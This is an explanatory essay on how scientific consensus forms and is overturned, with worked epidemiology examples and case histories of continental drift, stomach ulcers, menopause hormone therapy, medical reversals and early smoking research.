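# Historical cases of overturned scientific consensus and industry-funded doubt

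## What is a scientific consensus, and what counts as overturning one?

A scientific consensus is the settled judgement of most researchers competent in a field on a particular claim, such as that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer. It does not require unanimity, and researchers can agree on one claim while disputing others in the same field. Climate researchers, for example, agree that people are warming the planet but still argue about how clouds will respond. Governments, courts and doctors rely on scientific consensus because they can rarely check the evidence themselves. Experts have sometimes agreed on something false, but in other cases they were right and companies with something to lose spent heavily to persuade the public that the question was still open.

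A scientific consensus is agreement among experts, who can be wrong, and a false claim can go through the same stages of acceptance as a true one. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* lists the usual signs that a question has closed: researchers take the claim for granted, journals lose interest in papers that merely confirm it, and textbooks print it without alternatives. Eventually people stop citing anyone for it. *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science* gives the example of physicists, who do not cite Newton when they write that force equals mass times acceleration.

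An overturned consensus is a settled expert judgement that the experts gave up because of new evidence or argument. This definition excludes cases where a parliament ignores its scientists or a single professor dissents. It also excludes the International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote that Pluto was not a planet, because astronomers changed the definition of "planet" without discovering that they had been wrong about Pluto itself.

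### Three patterns

Two more terms are needed. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone, usually an industry, promotes on purpose about a claim that the evidence supports well. Manufactured consensus is expert agreement that exists largely because an interested party chose, funded or controlled the research. With these, the historical cases fall into three patterns:

- A consensus overturned by evidence: most geologists denied that continents move sideways until the 1960s, when new evidence changed their minds.
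- A sound consensus publicly denied: cigarette companies disputed for decades that smoking causes lung cancer.
- A consensus shaped by funding: makers of leaded petrol and their suppliers paid for most of the early research behind the view that lead from exhausts was harmless.

The consensus that tobacco is harmful formed in the 1950s and early 1960s. The industry denied it, but it was sound and nobody has overturned it since. The view that was overturned in the 1950s was an earlier one about why lung cancer was becoming so common. Many doctors had attributed the rise to polluted air or to better diagnosis of a disease that had always been there but that physicians had missed. Tobacco is therefore poor evidence that scientific consensus cannot be trusted, though people often use it that way.

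According to the European Environment Agency, interest groups often have two major goals, influencing policy-making and influencing litigation. Companies that promote doubt do not need to win the scientific argument to achieve these goals, because keeping it unresolved may work as well.

Manufactured consensus is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary consensus from the outside. In *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, John Hawks describes a milder version of this problem that affects all research. Scientists in one field often train under the same advisers, get money from the same agencies and answer to the same reviewers, so a dozen studies that agree may be less independent than they look. This is a much greater concern when one company funds the studies.

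### How to observe a consensus

The most familiar evidence of a consensus is an assessment report. A committee of specialists reads the literature and publishes a joint conclusion, with reasons that readers can check. The US Surgeon General's advisers did this for smoking in 1964, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does it for climate. But such reports take years, and many questions never get one. Without one, people contradict each other about what the experts think. When the US Supreme Court heard a case on same-sex marriage in 2013, Justice Antonin Scalia spoke of "considerable disagreement" among sociologists about how the children of same-sex couples fare, but the American Sociological Association had told the court that parents' sex had no bearing on children's wellbeing.

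One way to measure consensus is to survey experts and report a percentage, but the result depends heavily on who counts as an expert. Landrum and Slater, in an essay on how to communicate consensus, list the use of a single percentage among the points on which researchers disagree. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, argued in 2025 that talk of consensus leads the public to imagine an opinion poll, which opponents can discredit by producing a few dissenters. Thorp prefers "convergence of evidence", meaning that independent lines of inquiry arrive at the same conclusion. Hawks doubts that the new phrase will help much. Thorp's point still applies to surveys, because agreement among experts is good evidence only if they had separate reasons for their views.

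Another approach is to count how many papers accept or reject a claim. The historian Naomi Oreskes reported in 2004 that none of the abstracts of 928 climate papers from 1993 to 2003 explicitly rejected human-caused warming. A later analysis of papers from 1991 to 2011, which its authors describe in The Conversation, found that agreement was already strong in the early 1990s. Such counts are hard to interpret because researchers stop restating a claim once it is settled, so an abstract that doesn't mention the claim may reflect complete acceptance or no opinion at all.

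Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, tried to do without expert readers altogether. Their idea was that rival camps in a dispute mostly cite their own side, and that as the dispute closes the camps merge. adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, explain the procedure and apply it to the question Scalia had raised:

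1. Search a database for all papers on the question. For sunlight and cancer, Shwed and Bearman combined words such as "solar" and "tanning" with words such as "melanoma".
2. Divide the papers into overlapping periods and, for each period, draw a network in which a link joins two papers if one cites the other.
3. Let an algorithm split the network into groups whose members cite one another more than they cite outsiders.
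4. Calculate how sharply the groups are divided, adjust for the number of papers, and follow the score through time.

The score, called modularity, is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected there if every paper kept its number of links but the links were placed at random. For example, if six papers form two camps of three and every paper is linked to both others in its camp, there are six links inside the camps. With one link added between the camps, six of seven links (0.86) are internal, against 0.50 expected by chance, so modularity is 0.36. Four more links between the camps lower the internal share to six of eleven (0.55) and modularity to 0.05, and the two camps are then almost indistinguishable by their citations.

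In 19,430 publications on same-sex parenting and neighbouring subjects, adams and Light found that modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell steeply over the next decade and then stayed low. They concluded that the field had come to agree, but modularity couldn't show what it agreed on, so they read the most-cited tenth of the papers from selected periods. The later papers overwhelmingly reported no differences between the children of same-sex parents and other children.

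*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes three paths by which scientific disputes close. Climate research followed a spiral, in which each answer quickly raised new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical, repeatedly returning to the same question. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat, with scientists answering irrelevant criticism from outside the field.

In *Detecting communities through network data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) objected that scientists sometimes cite papers to attack them, and that even a small proportion of hostile citations changes which groups the algorithm finds. They also argued that the groups were mostly specialised subfields, not opposing camps. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman replied that someone would have to judge which citations were hostile, which would bring back the expert opinion they had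 set out to avoid.

The smoking literature supports the critics' case. By the citation measure, it looked sharply divided in the 1970s, years after the Surgeon General's report. A summary of Shwed's research project on Grantome, a database of grants, traces the division to scientists developing a safer cigarette, and *Robust Science* (Shwed, 2015) describes that work as a collaboration with the tobacco industry. Scientists trying to make a less hazardous cigarette had presumably accepted that cigarettes are hazardous, so the split in the network, though real, was probably not about whether smoking causes cancer.

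A falling modularity score is also ambiguous, because it can fall without a dispute being resolved. In *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026) used a related kind of network, which links two papers when a third cites both. Modularity fell in superstring theory around its breakthrough in the mid-1980s, and they interpret such falls as separate bodies of knowledge merging into a new research area. Citation networks are therefore better used to check assessment reports than to replace them.

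### Terms from epidemiology

Arguments over whether a product makes people ill usually depend on a few kinds of study. In a case-control study, researchers compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. This is fairly quick, but it requires a well-chosen comparison group and often relies on people's memories. In a cohort study, researchers record people's exposures first and then follow them to see who falls ill, which can take decades. In a randomised trial, they assign a treatment or exposure at random, so that all other differences are spread roughly evenly between the groups. Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke for thirty years, so the human evidence on cigarettes came mainly from case-control and cohort studies.

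The basic result of a cohort study is the relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. A higher figure may mean that the exposure causes the disease, or it may come from a confounder, a third factor linked to both exposure and disease. A confounder can make a harmless exposure look harmful or a harmful one look harmless. As an invented example, suppose researchers follow 20,000 people to find out whether coffee causes lung cancer.

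| | Coffee drinkers: cases / people | Non-drinkers: cases / people | Relative risk for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 60 / 6,000 (10 per 1,000) | 20 / 2,000 (10 per 1,000) | 1.0 |
| Non-smokers | 4 / 4,000 (1 per 1,000) | 8 / 8,000 (1 per 1,000) | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 64 / 10,000 (6.4 per 1,000) | 28 / 10,000 (2.8 per 1,000) | 2.3 |

Coffee makes no difference to the risk among smokers or among non-smokers. In the bottom row, coffee drinkers have 2.3 times the risk of non-drinkers (6.4 divided by 2.8) only because 60% of them smoke, compared with 20% of non-drinkers. Comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, as the upper rows do, removes the difference, but researchers can do this only for confounders they have measured. A critic can always suggest one they haven't, which is sometimes a good objection and sometimes a way to stall.

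Case-control researchers cannot calculate disease rates directly, because they choose how many sick and healthy people to include. They instead use the odds ratio, which is the odds of exposure among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. In the invented population, 80 of the people with lung cancer smoked and 12 did not, so their odds of smoking were 6.67 to 1. Among everyone else, 7,920 smoked and 11,988 did not, so the odds were 0.66 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore about 10.1, close to the relative risk of 10 (10 per 1,000 against 1 per 1,000). The two are close when the disease is rare.

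A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could sway a researcher's judgement, whether or not it actually does.

### Kuhn, Laudan and the argument from past error

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the best-known account of how scientists change their minds. Kuhn held that they spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. Results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate, and some eventually provoke a crisis, but researchers abandon the paradigm only when a credible rival is available. He thought that most scientists were right to resist, since many anomalies do get solved, so in his view resistance to a new theory is not a sign of corruption. For example, scientists could not use Newtonian theory to explain a feature of the Moon's orbit for sixty years, until Alexis Clairaut managed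 it in 1750.

The philosopher Larry Laudan read the same history more pessimistically. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he attacked the idea that a scientific theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. He listed theories that once worked well but were built around things scientists no longer believe exist, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He reckoned that one could find half a dozen of these theories for every successful theory whose objects we still believe in. Many readers have gone further and concluded that today's theories will probably turn out to be wrong too.

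The main reply, from Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, is that the parts of old theories that produced their successes tended to survive, while the parts that didn't contribute were dropped. Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light, for instance, remained in use after physicists abandoned the ether. Kyle Stanford objected that this argument is too easy to make in hindsight, because it uses present theory to judge both what was true in the old theory and what made it work. Psillos answered that historians can identify the source of a past success without asking what later survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* adds a simpler objection, that the pessimistic conclusion ignores how much better the evidence for current theories may be. The evidence for the four humours of ancient medicine, for example, was never comparable to the evidence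 physicians have now.

Laudan's argument is also weaker against some kinds of claim than others. Most of the theories Laudan lists concern hidden substances or mechanisms. The example of the fixed continents is closer to an ordinary factual error, and is more worrying for anyone who relies on experts. But the claim that smoking causes lung cancer rests largely on counts of who smoked and who died, and those counts would still hold even if biologists completely changed their explanation of how tumours begin.

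## When have experts agreed and been wrong?

For about fifty years, most geologists denied that continents could move. Doctors long attributed stomach ulcers to acid, and in the 1990s many prescribed hormones to older women to prevent heart disease. These beliefs had respectable evidence behind them, and experts gave them up when better evidence arrived.

### Continental drift

Nineteenth-century geologists mostly explained mountains by supposing that the Earth was cooling and therefore shrinking. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared the planet to a drying apple, whose skin wrinkles as the inside contracts. He thought pieces of crust had collapsed to form the ocean floors, and that land and sea floor could change places over time. In the United States, James Dwight Dana taught that the continents and oceans had always been roughly where they are now. Continents did not move sideways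 in either version.

Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes three discoveries that had undermined the theory of a cooling, shrinking Earth by the early twentieth century. Geologists in the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could explain. Measurements of gravity showed that mountains float on denser material beneath them, a principle called isostasy, so a continent could not simply sink and become ocean floor. Physicists also discovered that radioactive elements produce heat inside the Earth, so nobody could assume it was steadily cooling.

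In January 1912, Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. He expanded the idea into a book in 1915. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together like pieces of a jigsaw. Palaeontologists had found the same fossil plants and animals on continents that oceans now separate, and some of the rock formations matched too. Traces of ancient glaciers in India, Australia and South Africa also made more sense if those lands had once been closer to the South Pole. Geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk, but isostasy made it hard to see how one could sink.

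Wegener's critics had some good objections. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed the continents towards the equator, but calculations showed this force was much too weak. He also put the speed of drift at about 250 centimetres a year, roughly a hundred times the modern figure for the widening of the Atlantic.

Several geologists proposed mechanisms for continental drift in the 1920s and early 1930s. Oreskes therefore rejects the usual textbook explanation that geologists dismissed drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents. John Joly, in Ireland, suggested that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer beneath the crust and freed the continents to move. Reginald Daly, at Harvard, thought that they slid downhill over a glassy layer. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drove slow currents in the rock below the crust, which rose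 beneath the mid-ocean ridges, split the continents and carried them along. Some critics objected that earthquake waves travel through this rock as if it were rigid. Holmes replied that the same material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a force that lasts for millions of years. Many geologists read Holmes's papers at the time, and a mechanism close to his is now accepted.

In Oreskes's account, American geologists rejected continental drift mainly because it conflicted with their ideas about how to do geology. They believed in weighing several hypotheses against one another, and they thought Wegener had started with a grand theory and then looked for supporting evidence. They also relied on a particular version of isostasy, in which lighter and denser blocks of crust balance at a uniform depth. John Hayford and William Bowie had used this version to predict the effects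 of isostasy across the United States very precisely, but drifting continents would have squeezed and thickened the crust in ways it did not allow. Drift also threatened the way geologists inferred ancient climates from fossil animals, which assumed that the present is a good guide to the past. A continent that had recently drifted into the tropics might not have tropical animals.

The missing mechanism probably mattered more than Oreskes allows. The broadcaster David Attenborough, a student in Britain in the late 1940s, recalled a lecturer who would not consider continental drift until someone proved that a force could move continents. But the missing mechanism cannot be the whole explanation, because European geologists had no proven mechanism either and, according to Oreskes, were more receptive. When geologists accepted in the 1960s that continents move, they still had not settled exactly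 what drives the movement.

Drift always had some serious supporters. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, published a long synthesis of the evidence in 1937. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology*, an essay from the late 1970s, describes the early supporters as almost exclusively from the Southern Hemisphere, but Holmes, Joly and Daly were from the Northern. In North America, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis had largely neutralised the fossil evidence for drift in 1933 by proposing that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had joined the continents from time to time. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain, but many geologists accepted the idea, and the American debate lapsed for about twenty years. Geologists in the 1930s could reasonably have doubted Wegener's version of drift, but they had little reason to treat the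 question as closed.

Physicists studying the Earth's magnetic field found the evidence that reopened the question of continental drift. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the field and keep that direction, so old rocks record where the magnetic poles once lay relative to them. In the 1950s, British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that rocks had moved relative to the poles, so either the poles or the continents had moved. If only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent should point to the same ancient pole. By the late 1950s, measurements from India and Australia suggested that they pointed to different ones.

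The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea. He proposed that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. Geophysicists had meanwhile shown that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, so that north becomes south. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, independently combined the two ideas. They predicted that if sea floor forms at a ridge while the field keeps reversing, the rock should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, mirrored across the ridge. The most recent lasting reversal happened about 780,000 years ago, so if each side moves 2 centimetres a year, the first boundary between stripes should lie about 16 kilometres from the ridge.

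Much of the data already existed, because the US Navy had funded surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War. By 1966 American and British scientists had confirmed the prediction. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, showed how to describe the Earth's surface as rigid plates that rotate on a sphere. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences. The change took about 55 years from Wegener's first lecture, but only about ten from the magnetic measurements in India and Australia.

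### Stomach ulcers

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. The slogan "no acid, no ulcer" dates from 1910, and the treatments based on it worked fairly well. The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could cause ulcers by itself, and in the 1940s he introduced an operation that cut the nerve responsible for acid secretion. The operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann add that many researchers of the 1940s and 1950s thought acid acted together with stress, personality and heredity, but rarely gave bacteria a role.

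Experts doubted that bacteria caused ulcers partly because earlier research on the idea had gone badly. At the start of the twentieth century, Turck fed bacteria to dogs and reported that they developed ulcers, but others could not reproduce the result. Edward Rosenow then argued that the responsible bacteria lived in and around the mouth, and he recommended surgery to remove the infected parts. The surgery was dangerous and impractical, and by 1940 the theory was discredited. Freedberg and Barron did find spiral bacteria in ulcer patients that year, but their study was small and inconclusive.

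In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. Palmer's staining method was unsuitable for spiral bacteria, a problem that Freedberg and Barron had already pointed out. Radomski and colleagues used computer-assisted text analysis on the English-language ulcer literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Palmer's error did not create the consensus, though it may have discouraged a few people from returning to the theory. Many later accounts nonetheless blame this one study for delaying research by thirty years.

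Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed curved bacteria in a stomach biopsy in 1979. Barry Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, began working with him in 1981. They studied 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in nearly all those with active stomach inflammation and in all 13 with duodenal ulcers.

This did not show that the bacterium caused ulcers. It might have settled in already damaged tissue, and many carriers never get an ulcer. The traditional test, Koch's postulates, requires researchers to isolate a microbe from patients, produce the disease with it in a healthy host, and then recover the same microbe from that host. Marshall tried to infect pigs and failed. In June 1984 he drank a culture of the bacterium himself, became ill, and recovered after taking antibiotics.

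After drinking the broth, Marshall developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He never had an ulcer, so Discover magazine's headline, *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, is wrong. His experiment showed that the bacterium could inflame one healthy stomach, but doctors still needed to know whether killing it would cure ulcer patients.

Acid-reducing drugs healed most ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back, so the important measure was relapse. In 1988 Marshall and colleagues published a trial in *The Lancet* in which 100 patients with duodenal ulcers took either the acid-reducing drug cimetidine or a bismuth compound, with an antibiotic or a placebo. Among patients whose ulcers healed, 84% of those who still carried the bacterium relapsed within a year, compared with 21% of those who had lost it. This comparison had a weakness, because the researchers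 had not randomly assigned which patients lost the infection.

An Austrian team led by Enno Hentschel published a cleaner comparison in 1993. All 104 patients took the acid-reducing drug ranitidine, and a random half also took two antibiotics while the rest took placebos. Ulcers returned within a year in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group. Because both groups took ranitidine, acid control could not explain the difference. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium.

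Marshall's work on ulcers met resistance but also won early support, although popular accounts often present him as a persecuted outsider. According to Discover, the medical elite thought they knew what caused ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise". In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected his conference abstract, which it ranked in the bottom tenth of submissions, and many of *The Lancet*'s reviewers disliked the 1984 paper. But *The Lancet* published it anyway, and a workshop in Brussels accepted the abstract. Researchers abroad were finding the bacterium by the autumn of 1983, and Australia's national medical research council funded Marshall's work the following year. Marshall later admitted that some of the early criticism was justified.

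The physician Kimball Atwood argued in *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that the persecution story is largely a myth, and that doctors accepted the new theory about as fast as the evidence allowed. The dates mostly support him. The American panel's recommendation came eleven years after the first letters in *The Lancet*, but only about a year after the Austrian trial. Much of the delay came from running trials and waiting a year to check for relapses.

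John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, was treating ulcer patients with antibiotics by the early 1960s. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript in 1966, and in 1968 he was fined 4,000 drachmas for his treatment. He was right that antibiotics could help, but he had no controlled trial, so other doctors could not easily tell him from someone selling a useless cure.

### Hormone therapy after menopause

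After menopause a woman's body makes much less oestrogen, which can cause hot flushes and weaken bones. Doctors have prescribed replacement oestrogen since the 1940s. In the 1970s researchers linked oestrogen on its own to cancer of the womb lining, and doctors began to add a second hormone, a progestin, to counteract that risk. According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), more than one in four American women took hormones in the 1990s, on the assumption that they would also reduce heart disease and dementia. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States.)

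That assumption had good grounds. Women have less heart disease than men before menopause and lose much of this advantage afterwards, and oestrogen improves cholesterol levels. Cohort studies also supported it. The best known, the Nurses' Health Study, reported in 1991 on 48,470 postmenopausal nurses. Those taking oestrogen had a relative risk of serious heart disease of 0.56 compared with those who had never taken it, after the researchers adjusted for age and other known risk factors.

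Some epidemiologists suspected a confounder, because women who took hormones tended to be richer, slimmer and more attentive to their health than women who did not. In 1994 Diana Petitti also suggested that people who take any pill reliably might be healthier than people who don't. In an earlier trial of heart drugs in men, five-year mortality was 15% among those who reliably took their placebo and 28% among those who often skipped it. The placebo could not have caused that gap, so the two groups must already have been different.

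Commercial influence complicates this case. In 2010, Adriane Fugh-Berman used documents released in lawsuits to show that the drug company Wyeth had paid a firm to draft favourable journal articles for academics to sign. Wyeth's marketing probably strengthened the consensus, but the main evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which the US government funded.

The first large trial to test whether hormones protect women against heart disease, reported in 1998, followed 2,763 women who already had the disease. Hormones made almost no difference. After about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had suffered a heart attack or died of heart disease. Supporters could still argue that hormones prevent heart disease in healthy women, even if they do not help those who already have it.

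The Women's Health Initiative, a large study funded by the US government, tested that claim. Its researchers recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus and randomly assigned them to a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. They planned to continue for about eight and a half years, but stopped in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the number of breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance and the harms appeared to outweigh the benefits.

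The table gives the first published results. A hazard ratio is similar to a relative risk, but it also accounts for when each event happened.

| Outcome | Hormones: cases per 10,000 women a year | Placebo: cases per 10,000 women a year | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | 2.13 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 |
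| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 |

The 29% increase in heart disease amounted to seven extra cases a year among 10,000 women, and about as many women died in each group. These risks are small for someone with severe hot flushes, but they were unacceptable for a pill that doctors were giving to healthy women to prevent disease. In a parallel trial, 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy took oestrogen alone or a placebo. Oestrogen increased strokes but had no clear effect on heart disease, and the women who took it had somewhat fewer breast cancers.

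Prescriptions fell sharply after 2002 in every age group, OPB reports, and all oestrogen products came to carry a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious type of warning. However, the women in the trial were 63 on average when they joined, more than ten years past the usual age of menopause, while most of the nurses had started hormones much earlier. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues combined the two trials and grouped the women by time since menopause. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.76 among women less than ten years past menopause, 1.10 among those ten to nineteen years past it and 1.28 among those twenty or more years past it. The trend was unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for women less than ten years past menopause was compatible with anything from half the risk to a slight increase.

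Timing did not fully vindicate the earlier cohort findings. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. The overall hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.96, so most of the apparent protection disappeared. The original comparison included many women who had been taking hormones for years, so it tended to miss those who had a heart attack soon after starting.

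In November 2025 the FDA began removing statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning. It later approved new labels for a first group of six products. Femtech Insider's *FDA Removes Black Box Warnings from Menopausal HRT Products* (2025) adds that oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining, and that the new advice is to start such treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

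The FDA says that randomised studies show fewer deaths and fractures among women who start hormone therapy early. Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, a law firm's analysis, notes that none of the studies cited to support the change was a large placebo-controlled trial, and that the agency did not convene a formal advisory committee. Consultant360, a medical news site, quotes a narrower warning from the American Society of Clinical Oncology that women who have had breast cancer should still avoid hormones that act on the whole body.

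The new labels do not restore the belief that the trial overturned. The FDA approves these drugs for hot flushes, vaginal symptoms and bone loss, but not for preventing heart disease. Doctors have instead reconsidered how they applied the trial, since many took results from women in their sixties and seventies as a warning to women of fifty.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody keeps a list of every scientific consensus and what became of it, so the overall error rate is unknown. Medicine comes closest to having such a record, because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use. When a trial shows that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler alternative, researchers call the result a medical reversal.

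*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles that concerned a medical practice, 363 tested an established one. The practice failed in 146 of these and held up in 138, while the other 79 were inconclusive.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with articles from 2003 to 2017. They also looked for later reviews of the evidence on each practice and dropped 19 apparent reversals that those reviews contradicted. Their final list of 396 reversals includes the hormone trials. *The frequency of medical reversals* reports a similar count for leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

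| Count | Articles on medical practices | Tests of an established practice | Reversals | Share of all articles | Share of tests of established practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

The 40% figure comes from practices that were not chosen at random, so it can be much higher than the share of all medical practices that do not work. Researchers rarely spend money testing a treatment that nobody doubts, and editors at leading journals prefer surprising results. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 50 are useless. If researchers test 75 practices they suspect, and 30 of those are useless, then 40% of the tests will be reversals even though only 5% of all the practices are useless.

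An established practice is also not necessarily a consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted any practice that guidelines recommended or that doctors regularly used outside research, and they acknowledge that some of these were not widespread. Some of the 396 reversals also involve the same practice. Two of the twenty examples they describe in detail are trials of heart bypass surgery without stopping the heart.

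Some of the reversals may be wrong. A trial can fail to show a benefit because there is none or because the trial was too small to detect one. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list a British trial of 160,921 women that tested yearly breast screening from about the age of 40. The relative risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.83, but the plausible range ran from 0.66 to 1.04, so screening might have prevented anywhere from none to about a third of these deaths. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors, recommended screening every two years from the age of 40. A later review of the evidence confirmed the reversal for only 209 of the 396 practices.

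The counts do support the narrower conclusion that doctors have adopted many treatments because the biology seemed plausible or non-randomised studies were encouraging, and that a substantial number of those treatments failed when someone finally ran a trial. Who pays for the trials may matter too. Industry alone funded 9% of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, although it funded 35% to 49% of the trials registered in a major public database from 2006 to 2014. Companies mostly test new products, so they would produce few reversals anyway, but they also have little reason to find out whether a profitable old treatment works.

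### Do fields have to wait for their leaders to die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

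The economists took the papers each scientist published in the last five years of life and used an algorithm to find other papers on the same narrow subject. The algorithm compared keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignored who had cited or worked with whom. This produced 3,076 small subfields. The economists matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive, and compared how the number of papers in each group changed after the death. They needed the comparison group because many subfields decline with age whether or not anyone dies.

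Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years the rise was large enough to offset the fall. The number of their papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% also rose, by about 38%. Most of these newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so they were not old rivals.

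Leading scientists did not seem to keep newcomers out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 scientists sat on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was about 13% where the scientist was in the more highly cited half and about 4% elsewhere, which fits this explanation. Growth also seemed weaker where former collaborators held influential positions, though these differences were less certain.

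The results only partly support Planck's claim. A dominant scientist can apparently discourage new approaches without doing anything improper, and a field may look more united than it would if more outsiders took part. But Azoulay and colleagues caution that the newcomers did not necessarily contradict the field's beliefs. They mostly applied newer ideas to its existing questions. Earlier researchers found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept a major new theory. Geologists and ulcer specialists do not fit Planck's description well either, because both groups changed their minds within about ten years of the decisive new evidence, too quickly for a new generation to have replaced the old one.

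## How did scientists come to agree that smoking causes lung cancer?

Lung cancer researchers changed their minds within about ten years. In 1950 many specialists still attributed the rise in deaths to polluted air or better diagnosis. By 1959 official bodies in Britain and the United States had named smoking as a cause, and the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, considered it the main one.

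### The rise in deaths

Lung cancer was rare at the start of the twentieth century. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported that recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Adjusted for population growth and aging, the death rate among men was about ten times higher in the late 1930s than in the first two decades of the century. In the United States, lung cancer deaths rose from under 3,000 in 1930 to nearly 27,000 in 1955, according to the ABA Journal's *Surgeon General links smoking and lung cancer*.

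Some researchers attributed most of the increase in lung cancer deaths to better diagnosis, since X-rays had made lung tumours much easier to find. Percy Stocks, a medical statistician, replied that deaths had risen as fast in rural districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic equipment. Better diagnosis probably explained only part of the increase.

That left two main possible causes, tobacco and air pollution from car exhausts, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires. Both had increased over the same decades, so researchers could not separate their effects using national figures. Thun explains in *When truth is unwelcome* that Doll and Hill at first suspected the roads and cars. They knew that residues from burning coal caused skin cancer in mice more readily than tobacco tar did, and both men smoked.

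German researchers had already found evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar ages. Only 3 of the patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men, which gives an odds ratio of about 5. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger, at the University of Jena, reported a more careful study. About 3% of their 93 lung cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 16% of 270 other men.

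Neither study had much influence abroad. The Jena paper came out in German in the middle of the war, when few foreign libraries received German journals, and the Nazi government's campaign against tobacco may have made foreign readers distrust German research. Doll and Hill cited Müller, but they thought his study and several others were too small to be conclusive.

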